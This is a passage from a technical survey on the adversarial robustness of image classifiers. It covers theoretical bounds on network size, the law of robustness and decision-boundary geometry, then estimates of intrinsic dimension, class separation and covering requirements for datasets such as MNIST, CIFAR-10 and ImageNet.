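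The classes can still be well separated, because each point is one grid step away from the nearest point of the other class, which makes R half a grid step in the maximum norm. Each point's ball of radius ε contains the grid position on the surface directly above or below it, so a robust classifier must give that position the point's label. Since any pattern of labels is possible, a network design that works for all of them must be able to produce every labelling of K^(d−1) positions.

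The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks with P parameters, this number is at most of order P². With K = 3 and d = 21, there are 3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion positions, so P must be at least about 3¹⁰ ≈ 59,000, ignoring constants. Li and colleagues prove that the required P still grows exponentially in d even if the classifier only has to keep its robust error below a fixed constant.

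This construction allows labels with no pattern, so the network has to store each one separately. The theorem proves that some data sets are easy to classify but require a very large network to classify robustly, though it does not establish that photographs are among them.

Li and colleagues show that when data lie on a k-dimensional manifold, a classifier of size exponential in k, rather than d, is sufficient, up to a factor of log d in the exponent. This result only considers perturbations that stay on the manifold, so it doesn't cover M^ε. Their lower bound for manifolds, which is also exponential in k, does apply to M^ε, because letting the adversary leave the manifold as well can only make the task harder.

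### Memorising balls around the training points

Robust memorisation is a weaker requirement than correctness on M^ε, because the network must give the right label only inside a ball around each of N training points. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) measure the difficulty by a ratio ρ, the radius of the balls divided by half the smallest distance between training points of different classes. Robust memorisation is possible for every ρ below 1.

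Their lower bound on the width of the first layer has a short proof. Let the first class be the d points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, and let the second class be the origin. The classes are 1 apart, so the balls have radius ρ/2. One unit is enough without robustness, because the coordinates sum to 1 in the first class and 0 in the second.

A first layer with w units measures the input in at most w independent directions, so changes perpendicular to all of them do not affect the network's output. Each of the d unit vectors has a component in the space spanned by these directions. The squared lengths of these components add up to at most w, so at least one has length √(w/d) or less. If that length is below ρ, an adversary can remove the component by moving the unit vector and the origin towards each other along it, by less than ρ/2 each. The network then gives both perturbed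 points the same label, which is wrong for one of them. To prevent this, the first layer needs at least ρ²d units. For d = 784, that is 196 units at ρ = 0.5 and 636 at ρ = 0.9.

*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) shows that much narrower networks, with width proportional to the logarithm of N, can memorise balls whose radius does not shrink as N grows. The two results are compatible because, as Kim and colleagues explain, the narrow networks work only for ρ up to about 1/√d, or 0.036 for d = 784. Projecting the data from d dimensions to w multiplies the distances between points by roughly √(w/d) but leaves the balls' radius unchanged, so larger balls would overlap.

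The next table applies Kim and colleagues' bounds to data with N = 60,000 and d = 784, the size of the MNIST training set. It ignores constants and logarithmic factors, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| ρ | Parameters some data sets need | Parameters enough for any data set |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.005 | 1,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.1 | 7,000 | 4 million |
| 0.5 | 150,000 | 2 billion |
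| 0.9 | 500,000 | 24 billion |

For tiny balls, robustness does not require a larger network. For larger balls, the required size rises, but the bounds differ by up to five orders of magnitude. In the second row, the network may also be wrong on an arbitrarily small share of each ball's volume, so it need not be robust by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's definition.

The lower bounds also apply to M^ε whenever M contains the points in question, because M^ε contains the balls around them. The upper bounds apply if the training points form a δ-cover of M with δ < R − ε. The network can then memorise balls around these points with a radius between ε + δ and R, which contain all of M^ε by the argument behind Theorem 3. This requires at most about Nd² parameters, where N is the size of the cover. N is exponential in k but does not depend on the codimension, so for fixed M, R and ε the sufficient number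 of parameters grows only as the square of d. This fills the gap left by Li and colleagues' restricted definition.

The bound is still loose. For PLANES in 502 dimensions with 1,682 training points and ε just below 0.5, it allows about 4 × 10⁸ parameters, while a flat boundary needs 503.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect size to smoothness directly. They consider n random training examples in d dimensions with labels between −1 and 1. The labels contain noise of average variance σ² > 0. If a model with p parameters fits the training labels with a mean squared error clearly below σ², then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

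√(nd/p).

Fitting the data takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a bounded Lipschitz constant takes about nd. About nd parameters are also enough, because a model that stores all n inputs and labels and places a smooth bump at each input has n(d + 1) parameters.

The proof assumes that the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, meaning that the output of any function with Lipschitz constant L is close to its average, except with a probability that shrinks like e^(−d/L²). Points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property. A smooth function is therefore nearly constant on most inputs, and the probability that it matches n random labels of 1 and −1 is about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves roughly like e^p different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

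In the strict manifold model with separate classes, the input determines the label, so σ² is zero and the law does not apply. Bubeck and Sellke explain that noise is essential to the theorem, because without it the family could contain a smooth function that fits perfectly. The score d(x, M_2) − d(x, M_1) is such a function, and in PLANES it has a simple formula. The law therefore limits how smoothly a classifier of a given size can fit noise, and training that stops before it fits the noise can avoid this limit.

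Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with results from Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks, a comparison they call highly speculative. Robust accuracy in those networks jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Using an effective dimension of 15 to 150 instead of the 784 pixels, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters, which is more than the networks had when accuracy jumped. For ImageNet, they estimate that good robust models need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹.

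These estimates rely on the order of growth, because the proven constants are tiny. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the law with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. Even under favourable assumptions, and ignoring a further logarithmic factor, the law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most √(nd/p)/512. For MNIST with all 784 pixels, this exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than 180 parameters.

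*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the condition on the input distribution and gives a lower bound on L of n^(1/d), up to constants, for arbitrary bounded data. With 60,000 images, n^(1/d) is 3.0 for d = 10 but only 1.01 for d = 784.

The law concerns the training data, whereas correctness on M^ε also involves inputs outside the sample. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between the two "a fantastic open problem". More and colleagues take a first step by showing that the robust training loss at radius ε is at most

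(√(ordinary training loss) + Lε)².

With an ordinary loss of 0.01 and Lε = 0.05, this is 0.0225. If the noise variance is 0.04, the robust loss on new data is at least 0.04, so a smooth network that has fitted noise is less robust on new data than on its training points. Without noise, this argument gives no lower bound on the gap between the two robust losses.

### A neighbourhood around the decision boundary

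Lezeau and Lotz (2026), in *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks*, put the tube around the decision boundary instead of the data. Because distance is symmetric, the boundary of a classifier that is correct on M lies outside M^ε exactly when M lies outside the ε-neighbourhood of the boundary.

A condition number measures how sensitive the label of an input x is to perturbation. It is the distance from x to a fixed centre p divided by the distance from x to the decision boundary. At a value of 50, a perturbation of 2% of the distance from x to p can change the label. The probability that a random input has a condition number above t depends on the volume of a tube around the boundary, so a bound on that volume limits the share of unstable inputs.

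The tube around a complicated boundary can have a large volume. Lezeau and Lotz bound this volume for networks built from Pfaffian functions. In a chain of Pfaffian functions, each function's derivatives are polynomials in the inputs, the function itself and the functions before it. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is Pfaffian because its derivative is σ(1 − σ). Pfaffian functions have a limited number of common zeros, which limits how often the boundary can fold back on itself.

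Their general bound contains a factor of 2^(h(h−1)/2) for h hidden units, which is about 10⁵⁷ for 20 units. For one hidden layer of width w with rational weights, their bound grows only polynomially with width. The probability that the condition number exceeds t is then at most a constant times wⁿ/t, where n is the number of inputs and the constant depends on n, the number of classes and the first-layer weights. This bound is useful for a few inputs but not for images, where n is in the hundreds or thousands. The extension to deeper networks is a conjecture.

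The theorem also assumes that inputs are spread uniformly over a ball or follow a Gaussian distribution, while data on M fill no volume. For example, if a flat boundary lies 0.5 above a single sheet of PLANES in three dimensions, the tube of radius 0.51 around the boundary fills only about 5% of a ball of radius 15 centred on the sheet, but it contains the entire sheet. So most random inputs in the ball have stable labels, but every data point is vulnerable at ε = 0.51. Lezeau and Lotz's condition number also measures whether a label is stable, not whether it is correct.

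Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly with each new direction, so the boundary was close to the images throughout large subspaces. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter, and the training method affected the boundary more than the network's design or accuracy did.

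On CIRCLES, the boundary needs more segments as ε grows, and it also becomes flatter because it turns less at each corner. At ε = 0, a triangle is enough, and its boundary turns by 120° at each corner. At ε = 0.99, a regular polygon needs 23 sides and turns by about 16° at each.

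## What is known about real image data

The guarantees for learning algorithms depend on the dimension k of the class manifolds, the distance R, the density δ of the training sample and sometimes the Federer reach. For CIRCLES and PLANES, we can calculate all four. For photographs and scanned digits, researchers have only a finite collection of images, from which they can roughly estimate some of these quantities but learn almost nothing about others.

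### Estimates of dimension

Most estimates of k come from the distances between neighbouring images. On a k-dimensional manifold, the number of sample points within a small distance r of a given point grows like r^k, so when k is large, most of a point's nearest neighbours are almost equally far from it.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used a maximum likelihood estimator based on this effect. Let T_j be the ℓ2 distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, and let K be the number of neighbours considered. The estimate at that image is

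1 / (average of log(T_K/T_j) over j = 1, …, K − 1).

If the three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3, the average logarithm is 0.75 and the estimated dimension is 1.3. If they are at 1, 1.1 and 1.2, the average logarithm is 0.135 and the estimate is 7.4. To get one estimate for a whole collection, Pope and colleagues averaged the logarithms over all images before taking the inverse.

| Collection | Pixel values | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
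|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

The method for estimating dimension was tested on artificial dog pictures from an image generator with only 10 free inputs, so the pictures' dimension is at most 10. The estimates were close to 10.

The neighbour method does worse in higher dimensions. Stanczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, constructed two sets of images with a known dimension of 100, and the neighbour method gave only 34 to 40. Their own method uses a diffusion model, which learns the direction in which a slightly noisy image must move to become more probable. Close to the manifold, this direction is almost perpendicular to it. They made many noisy copies of an image and counted the independent directions the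 model produced. This count is the codimension, and subtracting it from the dimension of the input space gives the manifold's dimension, k. Their method gave 100 and 98 for the two sets.

For MNIST, Stanczuk and colleagues estimated dimensions from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9, whereas the neighbour method gave about 14 for the whole collection. Their figure for each digit is the largest estimate at any of the images they tried. To support their estimates, they also trained networks to compress digits into a limited number of values and then reconstruct them. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at 14 values and levelled off only near their own estimate.

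These two methods may measure variation at different scales. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports a diffusion-based estimate of 97 for ordinary MNIST images and about 30 for the same images shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels. Shrinking an image mainly removes fine detail, so much of the higher figure probably comes from slight variations along the edges of the pen strokes.

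Other methods also give differing estimates of intrinsic dimension. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight of them to images of the digit 1 and got estimates from 7.9 to 84.7, although seven were below 16. The same methods gave 3.5 to 25.7 for photographs of a sculpted face, where only the camera position and lighting vary and the accepted dimension is 3.

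In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) applied five methods of estimating intrinsic dimension to single classes of images. The estimates ranged from 12 to 20 for two MNIST digits, from 16 to 34 for two CIFAR-10 classes and from 21 to 59 for two ImageNet classes. They then normalised the contrast of the ImageNet koala images by subtracting each image's average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation of its pixel values, and the estimate from one established method rose from 24.9 to 72.2. This operation cannot add dimensions to a manifold and can remove at most two, so at least one of those two estimates must be badly wrong.

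They attribute this to differences in contrast between images, which distort the method's estimates. On artificial data of dimension 70, the method estimated a dimension of 71.9 when all points had comparable amplitudes and 22.8 when the amplitudes varied about as much as in real images.

The codimension is large under every estimate. Even if the MNIST manifold had 152 dimensions, more than 600 of the 784 dimensions would be perpendicular to it, and the estimates for CIFAR-10 leave about 3,000. In ordinary training, the data therefore provide little information about many directions. The uncertainty in k matters much more for the required sample size, which grows exponentially with k.

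### One manifold, several or none

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, tested whether image data consist of several separate pieces. Many image generators use a continuous function to turn random noise into images. If the noise fills a connected region, the generated images also form a connected set, so one such generator can't exactly reproduce data made of separate pieces. Brown and colleagues compared a single generator with a set of generators, one per class, that used the same total computation. As a control, they trained another set of generators on random subsets of the data. The table gives a standard score, with lower values for more realistic images.

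| Collection | One generator | One per class | One per random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

On the first two collections, splitting by class helped, but splitting at random did not. Brown and colleagues attribute the opposite result on CIFAR-100 to the small number of images per class. The experiment suggests that the classes are mostly apart, but it can't show that the distance between them is positive, because separate generators would probably still do better if a few rare images connected two classes.

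They also applied the neighbour method to each class separately. The estimated dimension varied between classes in every collection except SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. In the collections where they checked, the estimate varied much less between random samples of the same class. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's definition allows for differences between classes, because each class has its own manifold and ε-neighbourhood.

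A single class may not be a manifold. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) argues that most real data have branches and vary in dimension from place to place. The letter Y, for example, is one-dimensional but not a manifold, because no neighbourhood of the point where its three lines meet looks like a piece of a line. *HADES* (2023) and *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales* (2022) present algorithms for finding such points, and both report unusual points or structures in image data. The second paper nevertheless considers the manifold hypothesis appropriate for natural images.

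Branching does not affect whether a robust classifier exists for ε < R, or the sampling conditions of Theorem 3, because both depend only on distances. But a Y-shaped set, like the V-shaped curve, has zero Federer reach, so Theorem 5, which bounds the volume of the sample neighbourhood, does not apply for any positive ε.

### The measured distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close differently labelled images are in the ℓ∞ norm. For every training and test image, they found the closest training image with another label. Restricted ImageNet is a selection of ImageNet classes. Each value in the fourth column is half the value in the third.

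| Collection | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images | Half of that | Smallest distance from a test to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few faulty images. Half the smallest distance is larger than the usual ε in every row, so the balls of radius ε around differently labelled training images don't overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that a classifier for these datasets need not trade accuracy for robustness.

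The training images are only part of M, and adding more images can only reduce the smallest distance. The fourth column therefore gives upper limits on R. For MNIST, R is at most 0.37 in the ℓ∞ norm, so no classifier can be robust on all of M^ε at ε = 0.4, which several experiments described earlier used.

To show that a robust classifier exists, we would need a lower limit on R, and the gap in a sample can be very misleading when the dimension is high. Suppose two classes fill two 20-dimensional cubes of side 1 that share a face, so that R is zero. Draw 25,000 random points from each cube. The expected number of pairs from different classes within an ℓ2 distance of 0.4 is at most

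25,000² · (ω_19/21) · 0.4²¹ ≈ 0.006,

where ω_19 ≈ 0.047 is the volume of the unit ball in 19 dimensions. The sample therefore almost always shows a gap of more than 0.4 between classes that touch.

If every image in a class lies within δ of a training image of that class, the true distance between classes is at least the measured distance minus 2δ. On CIFAR-10, a δ below 0.075 would guarantee R > 0.031, but nobody knows δ.

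Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't determine the underlying classes, but argue that any very close pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets. In CIFAR-10, none of the 10,000 test images has a differently labelled training image within 2ε. If the test images are random draws, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.03% of new images would have one. This is encouraging for robust accuracy, but it doesn't constrain R, which a single pair can reduce to zero.

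The measured distance is also a poor guide to how large training perturbations should be. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) derived a radius from the separation between classes and compared it with the training radius that gave the best overall accuracy. The best radius was about twice the derived one on two-dimensional data, but less than a fifth of the derived one on CIFAR-10.

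### Duplicates, wrong labels and ambiguous images

An image that appears twice with different labels reduces R to zero. Yang and colleagues found one such duplicate in SVHN, along with one extremely noisy image. Removing three of the 73,257 training images raised the smallest distance to the 0.094 in the table. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. *OCCAM* (2024) reports four duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 images from Tiny ImageNet.

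Three images make up 0.004% of SVHN, so they have almost no effect on robust accuracy, but whether a robust classifier exists in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's sense depends on them. R is informative only after researchers discard such images, as Yang and colleagues did and as adversarial pruning does automatically.

Correcting a wrong label solves the problem if the image clearly belongs to one class. It doesn't help with an ambiguous image, such as a digit that half of readers take for a 4 and half for a 9. If both classes contain the image, they intersect and R is zero. Excluding it from both classes may not help either, because slightly clearer versions of the same digit may belong to different classes and lie very close together.

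Brown and colleagues expect that gradually changing a 2 into an 8 would produce images that are neither, which would leave a gap between the two classes. This is plausible for a 2 and an 8 but less so for a 4 and a 9. Yang and colleagues accept that some dogs may look like cats but note that such pictures are mostly absent from standard datasets. The distances in the table may therefore partly reflect how people selected the images, and classes could be closer together in photographs from ordinary use.

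### The Federer reach

The class distances also bound the Federer reach from above, since it is never larger than R in the ℓ2 norm. The closest differently labelled pair in CIFAR-10 is 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so its ℓ2 distance is at most 0.212 × √3072 ≈ 11.8. The Federer reach is therefore at most half of this, 5.9, and could be far smaller.

A finite sample cannot establish a positive lower bound on either reach without further assumptions. For example, the training sample for CIRCLES in the plane should have a gap of about 0.14 somewhere on the outer circle. If we replace the arc in this gap with a narrow spike that reaches inwards to touch the inner circle, none of the 2,000 training points moves, but both R and the Federer reach fall from 1 to 0. Ruling out the spike requires an assumption about the shape of the classes that the sample cannot confirm.

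Cholaquidis, Fraiman and Moreno (2021) prove in *Universally consistent estimation of the reach* that, for data with a probability density, no finite sample can determine whether the reach of the region the data come from is zero. If the reach is positive, their estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows.

Stronger assumptions give a rate of convergence. For one class of smooth manifolds of dimension k, *Estimating the reach of a manifold via its convexity defect function* (2020) bounds the average error of an estimate from n points by a constant times

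(log n / (n − 1))^(1/k).

With k = 20, this factor is 0.66 for 50,000 points and 0.53 for 5 million, so a hundred times as much data improves the bound by only a fifth. The constant is unknown, so it is difficult to say how accurate any particular estimate is. The estimator in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* also starts from an idealised setting in which the tangent plane at every data point is known.

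*Inference for Dispersion and Curvature of Random Objects* (2025) uses the 60,000 MNIST training images to estimate the intrinsic curvature of the set of images of each digit. These estimates don't determine the set's Federer reach, because intrinsic curvature depends only on distances along a surface, whereas the reach also depends on how the surface sits in space. For example, rolling a flat sheet of paper into a long tube of radius 0.2 leaves its intrinsic curvature at zero but reduces its reach from infinity to 0.2.

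### How many images a cover would take

Theorem 3 guarantees robustness if the training sample is a sufficiently fine δ-cover of M. Suppose M is a 20-dimensional cube of side 10 and δ is 0.5. The centre of a grid cell is farthest from the grid points, at a distance of √20/2 times the spacing. The spacing must therefore be at most 1/√20 ≈ 0.22, which takes 45 points along each side and

45²⁰ ≈ 10³³

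points altogether. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

The next table repeats the calculation for other dimensions. The last column gives a lower limit for any arrangement of points, because the balls of radius δ around them must together have at least the volume of the cube.

| Dimension k | Points in a grid | Least possible number |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 13 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
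| 20 | 10³³ | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 26 | 2 × 10⁴⁴ | 10³⁷ |
| 100 | 10²⁰⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁶⁹ |

The first row uses the lowest estimate for MNIST, and the rows for 13 and 26 use the lowest and highest neighbour estimates for CIFAR-10. By the same volume argument, 50,000 points can't cover the 20-dimensional cube unless δ is at least about 7. A single point at the cube's centre covers it with δ = 22.4.

The shape and size of the cube are only illustrative, since nobody knows the extent of M for photographs. Even a large number of very thin directions can have little effect on the size of a cover. Suppose M extends by 10 in 20 directions and by only 0.02 in another 100. The thin directions together move a point by at most 0.01 × √100 = 0.1 from the middle, so the grid for the 20 wide directions still covers M with δ = √(0.5² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.51. The higher estimates for MNIST may therefore make little difference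 if the additional dimensions consist of fine detail.

A simpler test, which doesn't require estimating k, R or δ, shows that photographs fail the condition. By Theorem 3 with ε = 0, a nearest neighbour classifier is right on every unperturbed image if δ is below 2R, so a single mistake on a correctly labelled test image proves that δ is at least 2R. Nearest neighbour classifiers make many such mistakes on photographs. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that this can happen even when the classes are well separated, because an image far from other classes may be even farther from the rest of its own.

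Covering guarantees therefore don't explain why trained networks classify many new photographs correctly, often even under attack. The training sample is far too sparse for Theorem 3 to apply, so the networks must rely on regularities that the theorem doesn't assume, such as features that images of one class share even when they are far apart in pixel distance.

Dimension still affects how many images a network needs. Pope and colleagues generated pictures of two dog breeds with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs and trained networks to tell the breeds apart. The networks needed more training images to reach the same accuracy when there were more inputs, but enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made little or no difference. This agrees with the covering theorems, in which the sample size depends on k and not on the codimension. The experiment measured accuracy only on unperturbed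 pictures, so it doesn't show whether the number of pixels affects robustness.

### Robust accuracy on training and test images

Robust accuracy on the training images measures how well a network has learned the sample neighbourhood X^ε, which consists of one ball around each image. Robust accuracy on test images estimates how much of M is safe from attack. The difference between the two shows how well success on X^ε carries over to the rest of M^ε.

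This difference is large for trained networks. Of the training methods Yang and colleagues compared, the three most robust were adversarial training and two related methods, TRADES and robust self-training. All three had large gaps between training and test accuracy, with and without attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's best joint network on CIFAR-10 also had a large gap.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the training methods, because the measured class distances leave enough room for a robust classifier. In their experiments, switching off random parts of the network during training (dropout) narrowed the gap for TRADES and robust self-training and raised robust accuracy on test images. Some of the gap was therefore avoidable, but the rest may not be, since the distances between sampled images don't determine R and a robust classifier may be hard to find from 50,000 images even if one exists.

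In two 2026 evaluations described earlier, both with ℓ∞ perturbations up to 8/255, Du and colleagues measured a robust accuracy below one half for a purification defence on CIFAR-10, and Zhang and Wang's network reached about one fifth on CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10, 8/255 is less than a third of 0.106, the upper limit on R from the training images, so the measured distances between the classes don't explain the low accuracy.

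These tests look for errors in balls around test images. An attack can miss some errors, so the tests give only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since 10,000 random test images give any proportion to within about one percentage point.

Paiton and colleagues followed 50 directions around each CIFAR-10 image, in a space with 3,072 dimensions, so even a thorough search covers little of the ball around each image. The perturbations that reached the decision boundary became noticeable to the eye only beyond the 50th direction for the ordinary network, and at about the 20th for the adversarially trained one. Blocking only the direction that an attack finds would therefore leave many others that also reach the boundary.

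The balls around 10,000 test images also leave out most of M^ε, so even a perfect score or a full set of certificates would show only that vulnerable inputs are rare.
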